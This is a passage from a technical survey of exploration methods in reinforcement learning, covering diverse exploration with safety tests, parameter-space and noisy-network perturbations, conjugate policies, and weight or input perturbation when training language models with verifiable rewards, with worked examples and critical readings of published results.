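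On the grid, each method ran 50 times, with 40 trajectories per round. Diverse exploration had a higher average return than the baseline from round 7 onwards and finished at 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.65 for the baseline. It approved an optimal policy after 16 rounds on average, while the baseline needed 22, a difference of 240 trajectories. Diverse exploration found an optimal policy in all 50 runs, and the baseline did so in 45. The average of 22 rounds probably understates how slow the baseline was, because the five failed runs would have needed more time.

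For all three tasks, Cohen and colleagues also report the total return over the whole of learning. A higher total means lower regret.

| Task | Single policy | Diverse exploration | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 605.0 | 675.6 | 11.7% |
| Mountain Car | 362.0 | 381.3 | 5.3% |
| Acrobot | 417.1 | 430.1 | 3.1% |

All three differences are statistically significant (p ≤ 0.001). The gains may be smaller on Mountain Car and Acrobot because the heavier mixing with older policies on those tasks leaves less variety to exploit. The faster learning did not compromise safety, since wrong approvals were rare on all three tasks.

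To measure variety on the grid, Cohen and colleagues calculated the joint entropy of the states and actions in the data:

H = −Σ p(s, a) log p(s, a)

where p(s, a) is the share of steps on which the agent was in state s and took action a. On the plain grid, an agent that always follows the same six-step route has an entropy of log 6, or about 1.8. If it alternates between the two routes along the border, which have no state-action pair in common, the entropy is log 12, or about 2.5. Diverse exploration collected data with clearly higher entropy than the baseline, and Cohen and colleagues attribute its better performance to this. But entropy measures only how widely the data are spread, and random stray steps would raise it too.

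The experiments show that the whole method beats its single-policy version, but not how much of the gain comes from sharing the trials. Diverse exploration also learns and tests several candidates per round, which gives it more chances to find a good one. To isolate the effect of sharing, both agents would have to learn and test the same number of candidates, and one would then run a single approved policy chosen at random. The theorems make this comparison, but they cover only the noise in the safety tests. Varied data may help just as much by improving the candidates that the agent learns.

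The evidence is also narrow, since it comes from three small problems and one baseline. Cohen and colleagues did not test epsilon-greedy or R-MAX, because they thought a method that also meets the safety requirement was a more suitable comparison. The results therefore do not show how much learning speed the agent gives up for safety. They also do not show how an equal split compares with other ways of dividing the trials, such as running the approved policies with the highest estimated returns more often.

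## Perturbing parameters in policy-gradient training

The 2018 version of diverse exploration learns each candidate policy separately and tests it before running it. This is a lot of work for a neural network whose weights change every few thousand steps. An easier way to get many policies is to start from one network and change its weights slightly.

As in PGPE, the agent adds a random perturbation ε to its central parameters φ at the start of each episode. After N trajectories, each with its own perturbation, it estimates the gradient as

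(1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ; φ + εᵢ) Âₜ

where Âₜ estimates how much better the action at step t turned out than the policy's average in that state. PGPE learns only from which perturbations did well, whereas this estimate also gives credit to single actions.

Each term in the sum is the gradient of a different policy, but the agent can average them because changing φ shifts all the perturbed policies by the same amount. The average shows how to improve the typical policy near φ. Suppose the return is 10 − (θ − 3)² and φ = 2, and the agent tries 2.5 and 1.5. The slopes there are 1 and 3, and their average, 2, is exactly the slope at φ, while either slope alone would be off by 50%. The errors from mirrored perturbations, ε and −ε, cancel whenever the return is a quadratic function of the parameters.

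### Choosing the size of the noise

The effect of a weight change on behaviour is hard to predict. If a controller applies a force equal to θ times the position, adding 0.1 to θ changes the force by 0.1 at position 1 and by 10 at position 100. In a neural network, the effect also changes as the network learns.

Matthias Plappert and colleagues dealt with this in 2018 by measuring the noise by its effect on actions. From time to time, the agent compares the perturbed and unperturbed policies on states it has visited and computes a distance d between their actions. Then it adjusts the standard deviation σ of the noise:

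σ ← ασ if d ≤ δ, and σ ← σ/α otherwise

where δ is the distance the designer wants and α is slightly above 1. With α = 1.01, the noise can double in 70 adjustments.

Using one σ for the whole network makes sense only if the layers are about equally sensitive to noise. Suppose a unit sums 32 weighted inputs, and noise with σ = 0.05 is added to each weight. The unit's total typically shifts by about 0.28 if the inputs are around 1 in size, but by about 28 if they are around 100. Plappert and colleagues therefore used layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside each layer to a common mean and spread.

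*Parameter Space Noise for Exploration* tested parameter noise with DQN, DDPG (which learns a deterministic policy for continuous actions) and TRPO (trust region policy optimisation, a policy-gradient method that limits the KL divergence of each update). DQN and DDPG can learn from another policy's transitions, so with these two the perturbed network only collects data. The tasks included games with discrete actions and simulated robots. Overall, the algorithms learned more efficiently with parameter noise than with action noise. With parameter noise, they also learned more efficiently than evolution strategies, which perturb parameters too but don't use the timing of rewards within an episode.

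The adjustment rule is still in use. *Hierarchical Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient for Autonomous Maze Navigation of Mobile Robots* (2025) applies it to robots in mazes, and *Learning to Explore with Parameter-Space Noise* (2026) applies the basic method to language models.

### Letting the network learn its noise

At about the same time, Fortunato, Azar and colleagues (2017), in *Noisy Networks for Exploration*, gave every weight its own noise level and let training set it. An ordinary layer computes y = wx + b. A noisy layer computes

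y = (μʷ + σʷ ⊙ εʷ) x + μᵇ + σᵇ ⊙ εᵇ

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The ε's are random, and the network learns the μ's and σ's by gradient descent. To save time, the agent can build the noise for each weight from one random number per input and one per output. A layer with 100 inputs and 50 outputs then needs 150 random numbers instead of 5,050.

Fortunato and colleagues argue that one change to the weights can alter behaviour consistently over many steps. But their DQN version draws new noise before every action, so it does not explore over whole policies in the sense used here and is closer to van Hoof and colleagues' setting of β = 1. The version for A3C, a policy-gradient method, keeps the same noise for the few steps between updates, which is still usually much shorter than an episode.

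Noisy layers raised the median score across 57 Atari games from 83 to 123 for DQN and from 80 to 94 for A3C, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 100. Fortunato and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain may come from easier optimisation rather than better exploration. They had expected training to remove the noise eventually, since a deterministic network can always minimise the DQN loss. In the five games they examined, noise fell in the last layer, but in three of them it rose in the second-to-last layer.

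### What later comparisons found

Later tests of noisy layers were less favourable. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) compared exploration methods using the same learning algorithm. On a set of mostly easy games, noisy layers always matched epsilon-greedy and occasionally beat it. On most games considered hard to explore, the two showed no visible difference.

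Mahankali, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Random Latent Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added noisy layers to PPO, a common policy-gradient method, and found no consistent improvement across 57 Atari games. In a four-room maze without rewards, noisy layers did take the agent beyond the first room, where plain PPO mostly stayed. Mahankali and colleagues suspect that noise usually changes behaviour too little to take the agent far from its usual paths. In their alternative, which also acts on whole episodes, the agent draws a random vector before each episode. This vector is an input to the policy and determines extra rewards for certain states. The method had the best overall score on Atari but did not help on Montezuma's Revenge, a game known for its rare rewards.

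Many DQN programs still use epsilon-greedy because it is easy to tune and debug, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *Beyond The Rainbow* (Clark, Towers and colleagues, 2024) uses both epsilon-greedy and noisy layers for the first 100 million frames of a 200-million-frame run, then only noisy layers.

*Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* directly tests episode-long noise on four simulated robots. The table gives returns for soft actor-critic, averaged over ten runs of a million steps. Jerkiness is the average squared change in the action from one step to the next, on a scale from 0 (constant) to 100 (jumping between the extremes).

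| Task | Return, no added noise | Return, action noise | Return, parameter noise | Jerkiness, action noise | Jerkiness, parameter noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,562 | 2,994 | 2,834 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Ant | 2,600 | 3,394 | 3,294 | 5.1 | 2.1 |
| Hopper | 1,661 | 2,434 | 1,685 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Walker | 2,216 | 2,225 | 2,294 | 3.6 | 1.8 |

Parameter noise made the movements much smoother, but on Hopper it was hardly better than no noise. A compromise that adds state-dependent noise and redraws the noise function every eight steps did better there, with a return of 2,646 and a jerkiness of 2.4.

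The Hopper result seems to conflict with the claim in *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) that noise held fixed for an episode has consistently matched or beaten action noise in continuous control. Tuning may account for some of the disagreement. *Actor-Critic Learning for Extended Mean Field Control with Deterministic Policies* (2026) points out that parameter noise is more sensitive to its scale, because its effect on actions depends on the network's structure. In that paper's experiments on controlling large populations, the two kinds of noise did about equally well on standard problems once tuned, but action noise converged more slowly on some problems where the outcome also depends on the population's actions.

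The number of parameters matters here as it does for PGPE, and *Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space* (Vemula, Sun and Bagnell, 2019) proves a similar dependence. An agent that can run only 20 variants of a network with 1,500 weights leaves nearly all directions in parameter space untried, so choosing the directions carefully may help.

### Conjugate policies

In *Diverse Exploration via Conjugate Policies for Policy Gradient Methods*, Cohen, Qiao and colleagues (2019) choose the directions with the help of the Fisher matrix,

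F = E[ ∇log π(a | s) ∇log π(a | s)ᵀ ]

which measures how strongly small parameter changes alter the policy's action probabilities. For a small perturbation ε, the KL divergence between the original and the perturbed policy, averaged over the visited states, is about

½ εᵀFε.

Two directions u and v are conjugate if uᵀFv = 0. This is like being at right angles, except that F defines the angle in terms of how the directions affect behaviour. Policies are conjugate if their perturbations lie along conjugate directions.

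An agent that uses TRPO gets such directions with little extra computation. TRPO follows the natural gradient, F⁻¹g, which corrects the ordinary gradient g for the fact that some parameters affect behaviour more than others. Inverting F would take a lot of computation for a large network, so TRPO solves Fx = g step by step with the conjugate gradient method. Each step moves along a new direction that is conjugate to all the earlier ones. TRPO normally discards these directions, but Cohen, Qiao and colleagues keep them as perturbations for the next round.

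### An example with two parameters

Suppose the gradient is g = (1, 1) and the first parameter affects behaviour four times as strongly as the second, so that εᵀFε = 4ε₁² + ε₂².

1. The first direction is the gradient itself, (1, 1). The best step along it has length factor 0.4 and leads to x = (0.4, 0.4). What remains of g is g − Fx = (−0.6, 0.6).
2. The second direction is this remainder plus 0.36 times the first direction, which gives (−0.24, 0.96), or (−1, 4) after rescaling. It is conjugate to (1, 1), since 4 × 1 × (−1) + 1 × 4 = 0. A step of 0.625 times (−0.24, 0.96) leads to x = (0.25, 1), which is the natural gradient.
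3. The agent scales both directions to the same divergence from the central policy, say 0.1. This gives the perturbations (0.2, 0.2) and (−0.1, 0.4).
4. It adds the mirror images, (−0.2, −0.2) and (0.1, −0.4).

The agent updates φ with the natural gradient and then runs five policies: one at the new φ and four perturbed policies around it. If it ran ten steps of the conjugate gradient method, it would get ten directions and 20 perturbed policies.

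The target divergence, called the perturbation radius, shrinks linearly during training, because good policies become more alike near the optimum.

The radius also takes the place of the safety test, which none of the perturbed policies has to pass. It is a weak substitute because KL divergence adds up over steps. A radius of 0.2 per step becomes about 200 over an episode of 1,000 steps, and two policies that far apart can have very different returns.

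### The argument from correlated gradients

Cohen, Qiao and colleagues argue that different policies make the averaged gradient less noisy. If k gradient estimates each have variance v and every pair has correlation ρ, their average has variance

v × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k.

Averaging 20 uncorrelated estimates reduces the variance from v to 0.05v. If the estimates have a correlation of 0.2, averaging 20 reduces it only to 0.24v, and averaging 40 reduces it to 0.22v. At that correlation, the variance never drops below 0.2v, however many estimates the agent averages. Reducing the correlation can therefore help more than collecting more estimates.

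The formula is correct, but the paper's use of it is doubtful. The paper treats standard TRPO as the worst case, with 20 identical policies and therefore perfectly correlated gradients. But identical policies run in separate episodes still have independent randomness, and the noise from this averages out as usual. The rest of the noise comes from the choice of perturbations, so it is zero without them. Mirrored pairs also cancel much of this noise in any direction, as in the example with slopes of 1 and 3.

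According to the paper's first theorem, two perturbations of the same ordinary length have the largest KL divergence and the least correlated gradients when they point in opposite directions along the parameter combination that affects behaviour most. The divergence claim is sound, but the gradient claim is less secure because its proof replaces a quantity that can be negative with its absolute value. In the actual method, the agent also rescales every perturbation to the same divergence, which removes the advantage of that direction. In the two-parameter example, the divergence between the two policies in any mirrored pair is 0.4.

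### Testing the diversity theorem

The second theorem states that conjugate vectors maximise the total KL divergence over all pairs of perturbed policies. A simple identity makes it possible to check this. Write ‖x‖² for xᵀFx. Then for any k perturbations,

Σᵢ<ⱼ ‖εᵢ − εⱼ‖² = k Σᵢ ‖εᵢ‖² − ‖Σᵢ εᵢ‖².

In the theorem's quadratic approximation, the total divergence is half of this. If all perturbations have the same divergence from the centre, the first term on the right is fixed. The total is then largest when the perturbations sum to zero, as they do in every mirrored set, whether or not its directions are conjugate.

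In the two-parameter example, the four conjugate policies have a total divergence of 1.6. Four of the six pairs contribute 0.2 each, and the two mirrored pairs contribute 0.4 each. If the agent instead ignores the second direction and runs (0.2, 0.2) twice and (−0.2, −0.2) twice, two pairs consist of identical policies and contribute nothing. The other four pairs contribute 0.4 each, so the total is again 1.6, even though only two of the policies are distinct.

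The theorem avoids this conclusion by requiring each perturbation to be a combination of conjugate vectors with no negative coefficients, so no perturbation can point away from another. Under that rule, the best two policies are (0.2, 0.2) and (−0.1, 0.4), with a divergence of 0.2, although the first and its mirror image would reach 0.4. Cohen, Qiao and colleagues justify the rule by noting that one can always flip the sign of a conjugate vector. That works for a single perturbation, but not for two that use the same vector with opposite signs.

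Under the restriction, the theorem holds when the divergences from the centre are equal, but it can fail when they are unequal. For example, if four conjugate vectors have ‖x‖² values of 10, 1, 1 and 1, using each once gives a total squared distance between pairs of 39, while using only the first two, twice each, gives 44.

The paper concludes that random perturbations are almost certain to be less diverse than conjugate ones. But its theory predicts that the two are equally diverse when the random perturbations are mirrored and scaled to the same radius, and the experiments used such perturbations as a baseline.

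### Results on three simulated robots

Cohen, Qiao and colleagues compared standard TRPO, TRPO with mirrored random perturbations and TRPO with conjugate policies, with ten runs each. Each method collected 21,000 steps per round on Hopper and 41,000 on Walker and HalfCheetah. Standard TRPO used all of these steps for its one policy, while the other two methods used 1,000 for the central policy and 1,000 for each perturbed one. The reported returns are averages over all the policies that ran, so they include any reduction in return caused by exploration.

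The first four columns after the task name come from the paper. The "predicted" column follows from the identity, assuming the radius shrinks steadily to zero during training.

| Task | Perturbed policies | Starting radius | Total KL, random | Total KL, conjugate | Total KL, predicted for both | Conjugate policies' advantage in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 20 | 0.2 | 38.1 | 53.5 | 40 | significant |
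| Walker | 40 | 0.1 | 77.6 | 82.7 | 80 | not significant |
| HalfCheetah | 40 | 0.2 | 156.1 | 192.5 | 160 | significant |

The random perturbations come within 5% of the prediction on all three tasks. The conjugate policies exceed it by 34% on Hopper, 3% on Walker and 20% on HalfCheetah. If the assumption about the radius is right, the extra divergence comes from something the quadratic approximation leaves out. For example, some conjugate directions may need large steps to reach the radius, and the approximation is less accurate for those.

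Returns were significantly better on the two tasks where the extra divergence was large. This fits the idea that diversity helps, though the evidence comes from only three tasks. Lower gradient noise explains the results less well. On Walker, the conjugate policies had clearly less variable gradients than the baselines but no significant advantage in return. On HalfCheetah, the gradients of the three methods were more alike, yet the advantage in return was significant.

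One possible explanation is that perpendicular directions give less redundant information. *Structured Evolution with Compact Architectures for Scalable Policy Optimization* (Choromanski, Rowland and colleagues, 2018) proves that mirrored pairs along perpendicular directions estimate a gradient more accurately than pairs along independent random ones. For an estimator that uses only returns, the squared error with N pairs falls by (N − 1)/N times the squared length of the gradient. If the return is noiseless and linear, this halves the error with 300 parameters and 150 pairs. But with ten pairs and the Hopper network's roughly 1,500 parameters, the error would fall by less than 1%, because random directions in such a large space are already nearly perpendicular.

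The conjugate gradient method's choice of directions is a more likely reason. It starts with the latest estimate of the gradient, so the agent tries policies slightly to either side of the centre along a promising line. A random direction among 1,500 parameters typically lies within two degrees of perpendicular to the gradient, so trying policies along it gives little information about that line. The experiments do not separate this effect from that of conjugacy, but a baseline with the gradient as one direction and random vectors for the rest would help.

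The comparison with standard TRPO probably overstates the benefit of both kinds of perturbation, because Cohen, Qiao and colleagues kept the randomness of the actions very low, and action noise is TRPO's only means of exploring. Larger values of the radius gave similar returns but less stable learning.

A further test on Hopper kept the total number of steps fixed and reduced the number of perturbed policies from 20 to 10, 4 and 2. With fewer policies, the agent learned more slowly, had lower returns and varied more between runs. Yet in the quadratic approximation, the average divergence between two policies rises from about 2.1 times the radius with 20 policies to 4 times with two, because a larger share of the pairs are mirror images. The agent therefore seems to benefit from trying more directions, which the total divergence does not measure.

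## Perturbing the weights of language models during training

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement-learning terms, the state is the question plus the answer so far, the action is the next token, and an episode is one complete answer.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each finished answer, for instance by comparing it with a known solution or by running code against tests. A correct answer usually earns 1 and a wrong one 0. With the common algorithm GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the model answers each question several times, and every token of answer i gets the advantage

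Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the correct ones get an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Exploration is therefore most useful on questions that the model almost always gets wrong, where a single correct answer gives it something to learn from.

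### Temperature and weight noise

At each step the model gives every possible token a score z, called a logit, and samples a token with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. This is action-level exploration because the model makes a new draw for each token. Dividing all the logits by T preserves the ranking of the tokens, but changing the weights alters the logits and can change that ranking.

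Suppose the next token can begin a routine method (logit 2), an unusual method (logit 1) or a mistake (logit 0). A small change in the weights lowers the first logit by 0.5 and raises the second by 0.8. For the last two columns, suppose also that the answer contains five such choices and that the change has the same effect on each.

| Setting | Routine | Unusual | Mistake | Unusual all five times | No mistake in five choices |
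|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 0.09% | 62% |
| T = 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% | 0.3% | 36% |
| T = 1, changed weights | 39% | 52% | 9% | 4% | 64% |

In a group of 16 answers, the chance that at least one follows the unusual method throughout is about 1% at T = 1, 4% at T = 2 and 48% with the changed weights. The higher temperature also makes mistakes twice as likely. But the change in weights was a lucky one, since another could have raised the logit of the mistake and made the model repeat it all through the answer.

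### One perturbed model per update

*Learning to Explore with Parameter-Space Noise*, from February 2026, introduced PSN-RLVR, which adds Gaussian noise to a copy of the model's weights before each update. The noisy copy generates all the answers, and the clean model learns from them. With 512 questions per batch and eight answers to each, one noisy copy generates 4,096 answers. The eight answers to a question come from the same policy, so they differ only because of token sampling.

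Adding noise only to the feed-forward blocks inside each layer worked better than adding it to whole layers or to the final output layer when the model had many attempts at each question. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.004 or 0.005 gave the best balance between results with one attempt and results with 256. At 0.006, the model solved more questions in 256 attempts but fewer in one.

Because the clean model learns from another policy's answers, the method gives each token a capped importance weight:

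w = min( π_clean / π_noisy, 10 )

The cap keeps rare tokens from dominating the update. The main measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the correction raised average pass@256 on five mathematics benchmarks from 74.3% to 76.9%. Plain GRPO scored 74.7%, so by these figures the noise helped only with the correction. However, the paper's plots show uncorrected noise scoring higher than GRPO at 16 or more attempts.

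The next table compares noise of 0.004 with the best of several temperatures, used either in training or only at test time. All scores are pass@256.

| Benchmark | Average answer, tokens | Weight noise | Best training temperature | Best test temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023 | 738 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 923 | 80.1% | 77.9% | 78.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 1,030 | 62.2% | 61.6% | 61.3% |
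| AIME 2024 | 1,978 | 81.6% | 72.7% | 71.7% |

The experimenters conclude that weight noise helps more with longer answers, because token-level noise accumulates and disrupts the reasoning. That is plausible, but the evidence comes mostly from AIME 2024, which has 30 problems. AMC scores had no room to improve, and the gain was smaller on AIME 2025 than on OlympiadBench, even though AIME 2025 answers are longer. In another table in the same paper, fixed noise of the same size scores only 74.6% on AIME 2024, two points above plain GRPO.

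The experimenters also tried two ways of adjusting the noise during training. One is the older rule that keeps the divergence between the noisy and clean policies near a target. The other has the clean model write two trial answers to each question and increases the noise if the answers are unusually similar and confident.

| Training method | Average pass@2 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 42.7% | 74.7% |
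| Fixed noise | 43.6% | 77.1% |
| Noise adjusted by divergence | 42.5% | 75.1% |
| Noise adjusted by trial answers | 44.1% | 79.5% |

The trial answers slowed training by about 8%. The paper attributes the divergence rule's poor result to delay, since the rule sets the noise for each batch from the previous batch. This explanation is doubtful because both rules change the noise by only about 1% per batch, so a one-batch delay hardly affects the noise.

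On a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, noise raised average pass@256 only from 72.0% to 72.5% and lowered pass@1 from 33.8% to 31.9%. Training without noise would therefore have been better for a user who wants one reliable answer.

### Learning how much noise each weight should get

*Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning*, from August 2026, presents a family of methods called 3PO. Its optimiser, IVON, learns a mean m and a standard deviation σ for every weight. Together these form an approximate posterior, a distribution over the weights that seem plausible given the training so far. A perturbed model is a draw from it:

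θ̂ = m + σ ⊙ z, with σ = 1/√(λ(h + δ))

Here z is standard Gaussian noise, h estimates how sharply the loss curves when that weight changes, λ sets the overall noise level and δ is a tiny constant. Weights to which the loss is more sensitive get less noise. At the starting value h = 0.001, σ is 0.001 for λ = 10⁹ and about 0.0003 for λ = 10¹⁰. The 3PO experiments used the smaller noise for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, less than a tenth of what PSN-RLVR used on the same base model. The figures are not strictly comparable, since the 3PO experiments first trained the model further on worked solutions.

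The three versions of 3PO divide the 16 answers to each question differently. In B3PO, a single perturbed model writes all 16, much as in PSN-RLVR. In M3PO, four perturbed models write four answers each, and advantages are calculated separately within each set of four. C3PO also uses four models but calculates advantages across all 16 answers. If one of the four models always solves a question and the other three never do, M3PO learns nothing from that question because the rewards within each set are identical. C3PO can still learn from it because it compares the 4 correct answers with the 12 wrong ones.

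C3PO discards an answer if its probability under the model used for the update is less than half or more than twice its probability under the model that wrote it. Without this filter, the reward hardly rose. The filter is strict because the published algorithm computes the ratio of the two probabilities over the whole answer. It discards a 1,000-token answer if the tokens are on average just 0.07% more likely under one model than under the other. The filter therefore mostly keeps answers that the perturbation barely affected.

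The table shows average pass@1 on six mathematics benchmarks. The three methods listed below GRPO are action-level baselines: a bonus for randomness, a temperature that rises when the model's outputs become too uniform, and a penalty on tokens that cause this loss of variety.

| Method | Olmo-3-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 35.0% | 32.7% |
| GRPO | 43.0% | 45.4% |
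| Randomness bonus | 42.4% | 43.0% |
| Rising temperature (Polaris) | 41.5% | 45.8% |
| Token penalty (KL-Cov) | 42.3% | 45.1% |
| B3PO | 42.7% | 46.2% |
| M3PO | 43.2% | 46.4% |
| C3PO | 44.0% | 46.9% |

The gains are small, but C3PO still beat GRPO by an average of 0.9 points (p = 0.027) when the experimenters repeated the Olmo comparison with three random seeds. On the code generation benchmark LiveCodeBench, C3PO scored 15.2% and GRPO 13.8%.

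C3PO needed less than 1% more arithmetic than GRPO, but each step took 4.2 minutes instead of 2.7 because current software is slow at switching between models. On the coding task, C3PO matched GRPO's final score after 162 of 270 steps. If the ratio of step times is the same on that task, C3PO reached the score in only about 8% less time than GRPO.

Several variations failed. With λ = 10⁸, C3PO's score on Olmo collapsed to zero. Replacing the learned noise with noise of the same overall size, spread equally across all weights, gave 42.1%, below plain GRPO. This suggests that learning the noise matters, but the replacement noise was also fixed, so some of the benefit may come from noise that changes during training. Starting from noise levels learned in the earlier training phase made no clear difference, probably because they were still nearly equal across weights. Giving each answer its own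 perturbed model and always taking the top-ranked token made training unstable, so C3PO still needs token sampling.

The two papers also disagree about what to measure. PSN-RLVR's main gains are in pass@256, whereas the 3PO paper considers pass@k after training a misleading measure of exploration during training. It instead takes the number of questions for which only the method being tested found a correct answer and subtracts the number for which only GRPO did. By this measure, C3PO and M3PO stayed ahead of GRPO throughout training, while B3PO's lead shrank.

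### Perturbing the input instead

Changing the input can also shift a model's behaviour for a whole answer. EDEN, the method in *Beyond Policy Rollouts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), appends one artificial token to the question. The token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, is that of a real token (the "anchor") plus random noise. Of the 16 answers to each question, 12 are ordinary and 4 use the extra token, with the same anchor but different noise. EDEN keeps the half of the perturbed answers in the batch with the largest advantages, positive or negative, and halves their influence. It makes no importance-sampling correction.

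| Model and measure | GRPO | EDEN |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, pass@1 | 58.9% | 61.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, pass@8 | 70.9% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, pass@1 | 64.9% | 65.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, pass@8 | 74.4% | 78.0% |

These averages cover six benchmarks. Including the two AIME sets lowers the smaller model's gain in pass@1 from 2.4 points to 1.0. EDEN also used a looser limit on how far an update may raise a token's probability. GRPO with the same limit scored 59.3% for pass@1 and 71.9% for pass@8 on the smaller model, so the limit accounts for part of the gain. On the AIME problems, EDEN raised pass@256 by 6.7 points for both models, or four more problems out of 60.

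On a model with half a billion parameters, GRPO had an average pass@1 of 45.7% and EDEN had 48.0%. Random noise without an anchor did worse than GRPO, at 43.4%, and anchors without noise gave 45.4%.

### Noise from rounding

Quantisation stores weights with fewer bits to save memory and time, and the rounding errors perturb the weights. *QeRL* (2025) trains models with four-bit main weights and a small set of extra weights at higher precision. It reports that rounding made the choice of tokens more random at first, and attributes faster learning to this. But the rounding errors stay the same from one episode to the next, so the agent gets one altered policy rather than a variety of policies.

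*QeRL* therefore adds random noise that shrinks during training. According to the paper, the model draws new noise at each forward pass. Since a language model makes one pass per generated token, this would be closer to action-level exploration than to a perturbation held for a whole answer. The table gives average scores on four mathematics benchmarks after training.

| Model size | 16-bit | 4-bit | 4-bit with added noise |
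|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 35.7% | 37.0% | 36.4% |
| 14 billion | 40.2% | 40.5% | 42.0% |
| 32 billion | 42.2% | 41.4% | 45.6% |

Rounding alone made little difference to the two larger models, and the added noise slightly hurt the smallest. On school mathematics problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored lower with two other 4-bit formats than with 16-bit weights. The gain in speed was clearer, as training ran 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast as with 16-bit weights.

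Other work treats rounding as a problem. In some systems, a rounded model writes the answers and a full-precision model learns from them. *AIS* (2026) corrects for the mismatch between the two models with importance sampling. *QeRL* avoids most of this mismatch by using the rounded weights for both writing and learning. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that rounding the model's output probabilities to 16 bits makes its choices less random over time. The rounding biases the ratio between new and old probabilities upwards, so updates that would raise the probability of unlikely tokens reach their limit too early.

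### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies use no token-level gradients at all. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, create 30 perturbed copies of a model in each round, let each answer a set of questions, and update the weights by

θ ← θ + α × (1/N) Σₙ Zₙ εₙ

where εₙ is the noise in copy n, α is the step size and Zₙ is the copy's reward, rescaled so that the 30 rewards have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. As in PGPE, the weights move towards the perturbations that did well. Each copy always picks its top-ranked token, so all the variation comes from the weights. The computer stores only the random seeds and regenerates the noise when it needs it.

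Qiu and colleagues tested the method on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. All methods used the same number of training evaluations, and GRPO sampled 30 answers per question.

| Model | Untrained | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.7% | 14.2% | 14.8% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2% | 55.1% | 52.8% | 66.8% |
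| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1% | 42.8% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

These results are surprising because thirty random directions span only a tiny fraction of a space with seven billion dimensions. Qiu and colleagues suggest that far fewer dimensions may matter for fine-tuning, but they did not test this.

*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) disputes the size of the advantage. It tested Qiu and colleagues' implementation on two small models and found evolution strategies within three or four points of GRPO, with GRPO still ahead on Countdown. It also reports that models trained with evolution strategies lost earlier abilities. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model to give short answers, however, evolution strategies earned about the same reward as GRPO while moving the model half as far from the original, measured by KL divergence.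 *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) also finds that the two methods reach similar accuracy but change the weights differently.

Later work perturbs the weights with less computation. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) builds the noise for each weight matrix from two thin matrices. In the simplest case, a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights needs 8,192 random numbers instead of about 16.8 million. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026), Kaya and Hashemi calculate that, under a simplified model, this adds only 0.098% to the sampling variance at that width. Their version tests each direction once, without also testing its opposite. In 14 settings with models of up to 14 billion parameters, it did significantly better in 11 for the same training time and significantly worse in none.

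### Are the perturbed models about equally good?

Diverse exploration needs policies that differ but perform about equally well. *Neural Thickets* (2026) suggests that large pretrained models have many such policies nearby in weight space. Its method adds random noise to a model's weights many times, keeps the copies that score best on a task and combines their answers by voting. This did about as well as PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies. Near small models, useful policies were too rare to find at random.

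Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains but doubt the explanation. They added a random bias to the logits instead of changing the weights, much like the shift in the three-token example. On most reasoning tasks, this worked at least as well as perturbing all the weights. The gains may therefore come from varied answers, selection and voting, in which case they are weak evidence of how many good policies lie near the original one.

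Selecting good copies also does not show that a typical copy is good. In *QeRL*, rounding the weights to four bits lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 28.9% to 25.7% before training, and C3PO's collapse shows how quickly larger noise can do damage.

None of these training methods requires a perturbed model to pass a performance test before its answers enter the training data. PSN-RLVR's divergence rule measures how much the noisy model's behaviour has changed, for better or worse, and its other rule depends only on the clean model. C3PO applies its filter after the answers have been generated. Evolution strategies score every perturbed copy, but they use low scores as training signals too.

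EDEN comes closest to a test. Before training, Liu and colleagues try 32 anchors on 200 questions, with eight answers per question, and choose a set of eight. They mainly look for anchors that produce at least one correct answer to as many questions as possible, so an anchor can be chosen even if its average accuracy is lower than the unperturbed model's. They don't repeat the check as the model changes.

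A wrong answer during this kind of training wastes only computing time, so a strict test would rarely be worthwhile. Suppose a perturbed model gets 40% of its test answers right. Showing with 95% confidence that its true accuracy is at least 38% would take about 1,600 independent answers. In the 3PO experiments, each of C3PO's perturbed models generated only 128 answers before the method discarded it. Reweighting old answers would not help much, because importance weights become extreme over answers of a thousand tokens.

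## Choosing policies so that regret stays low

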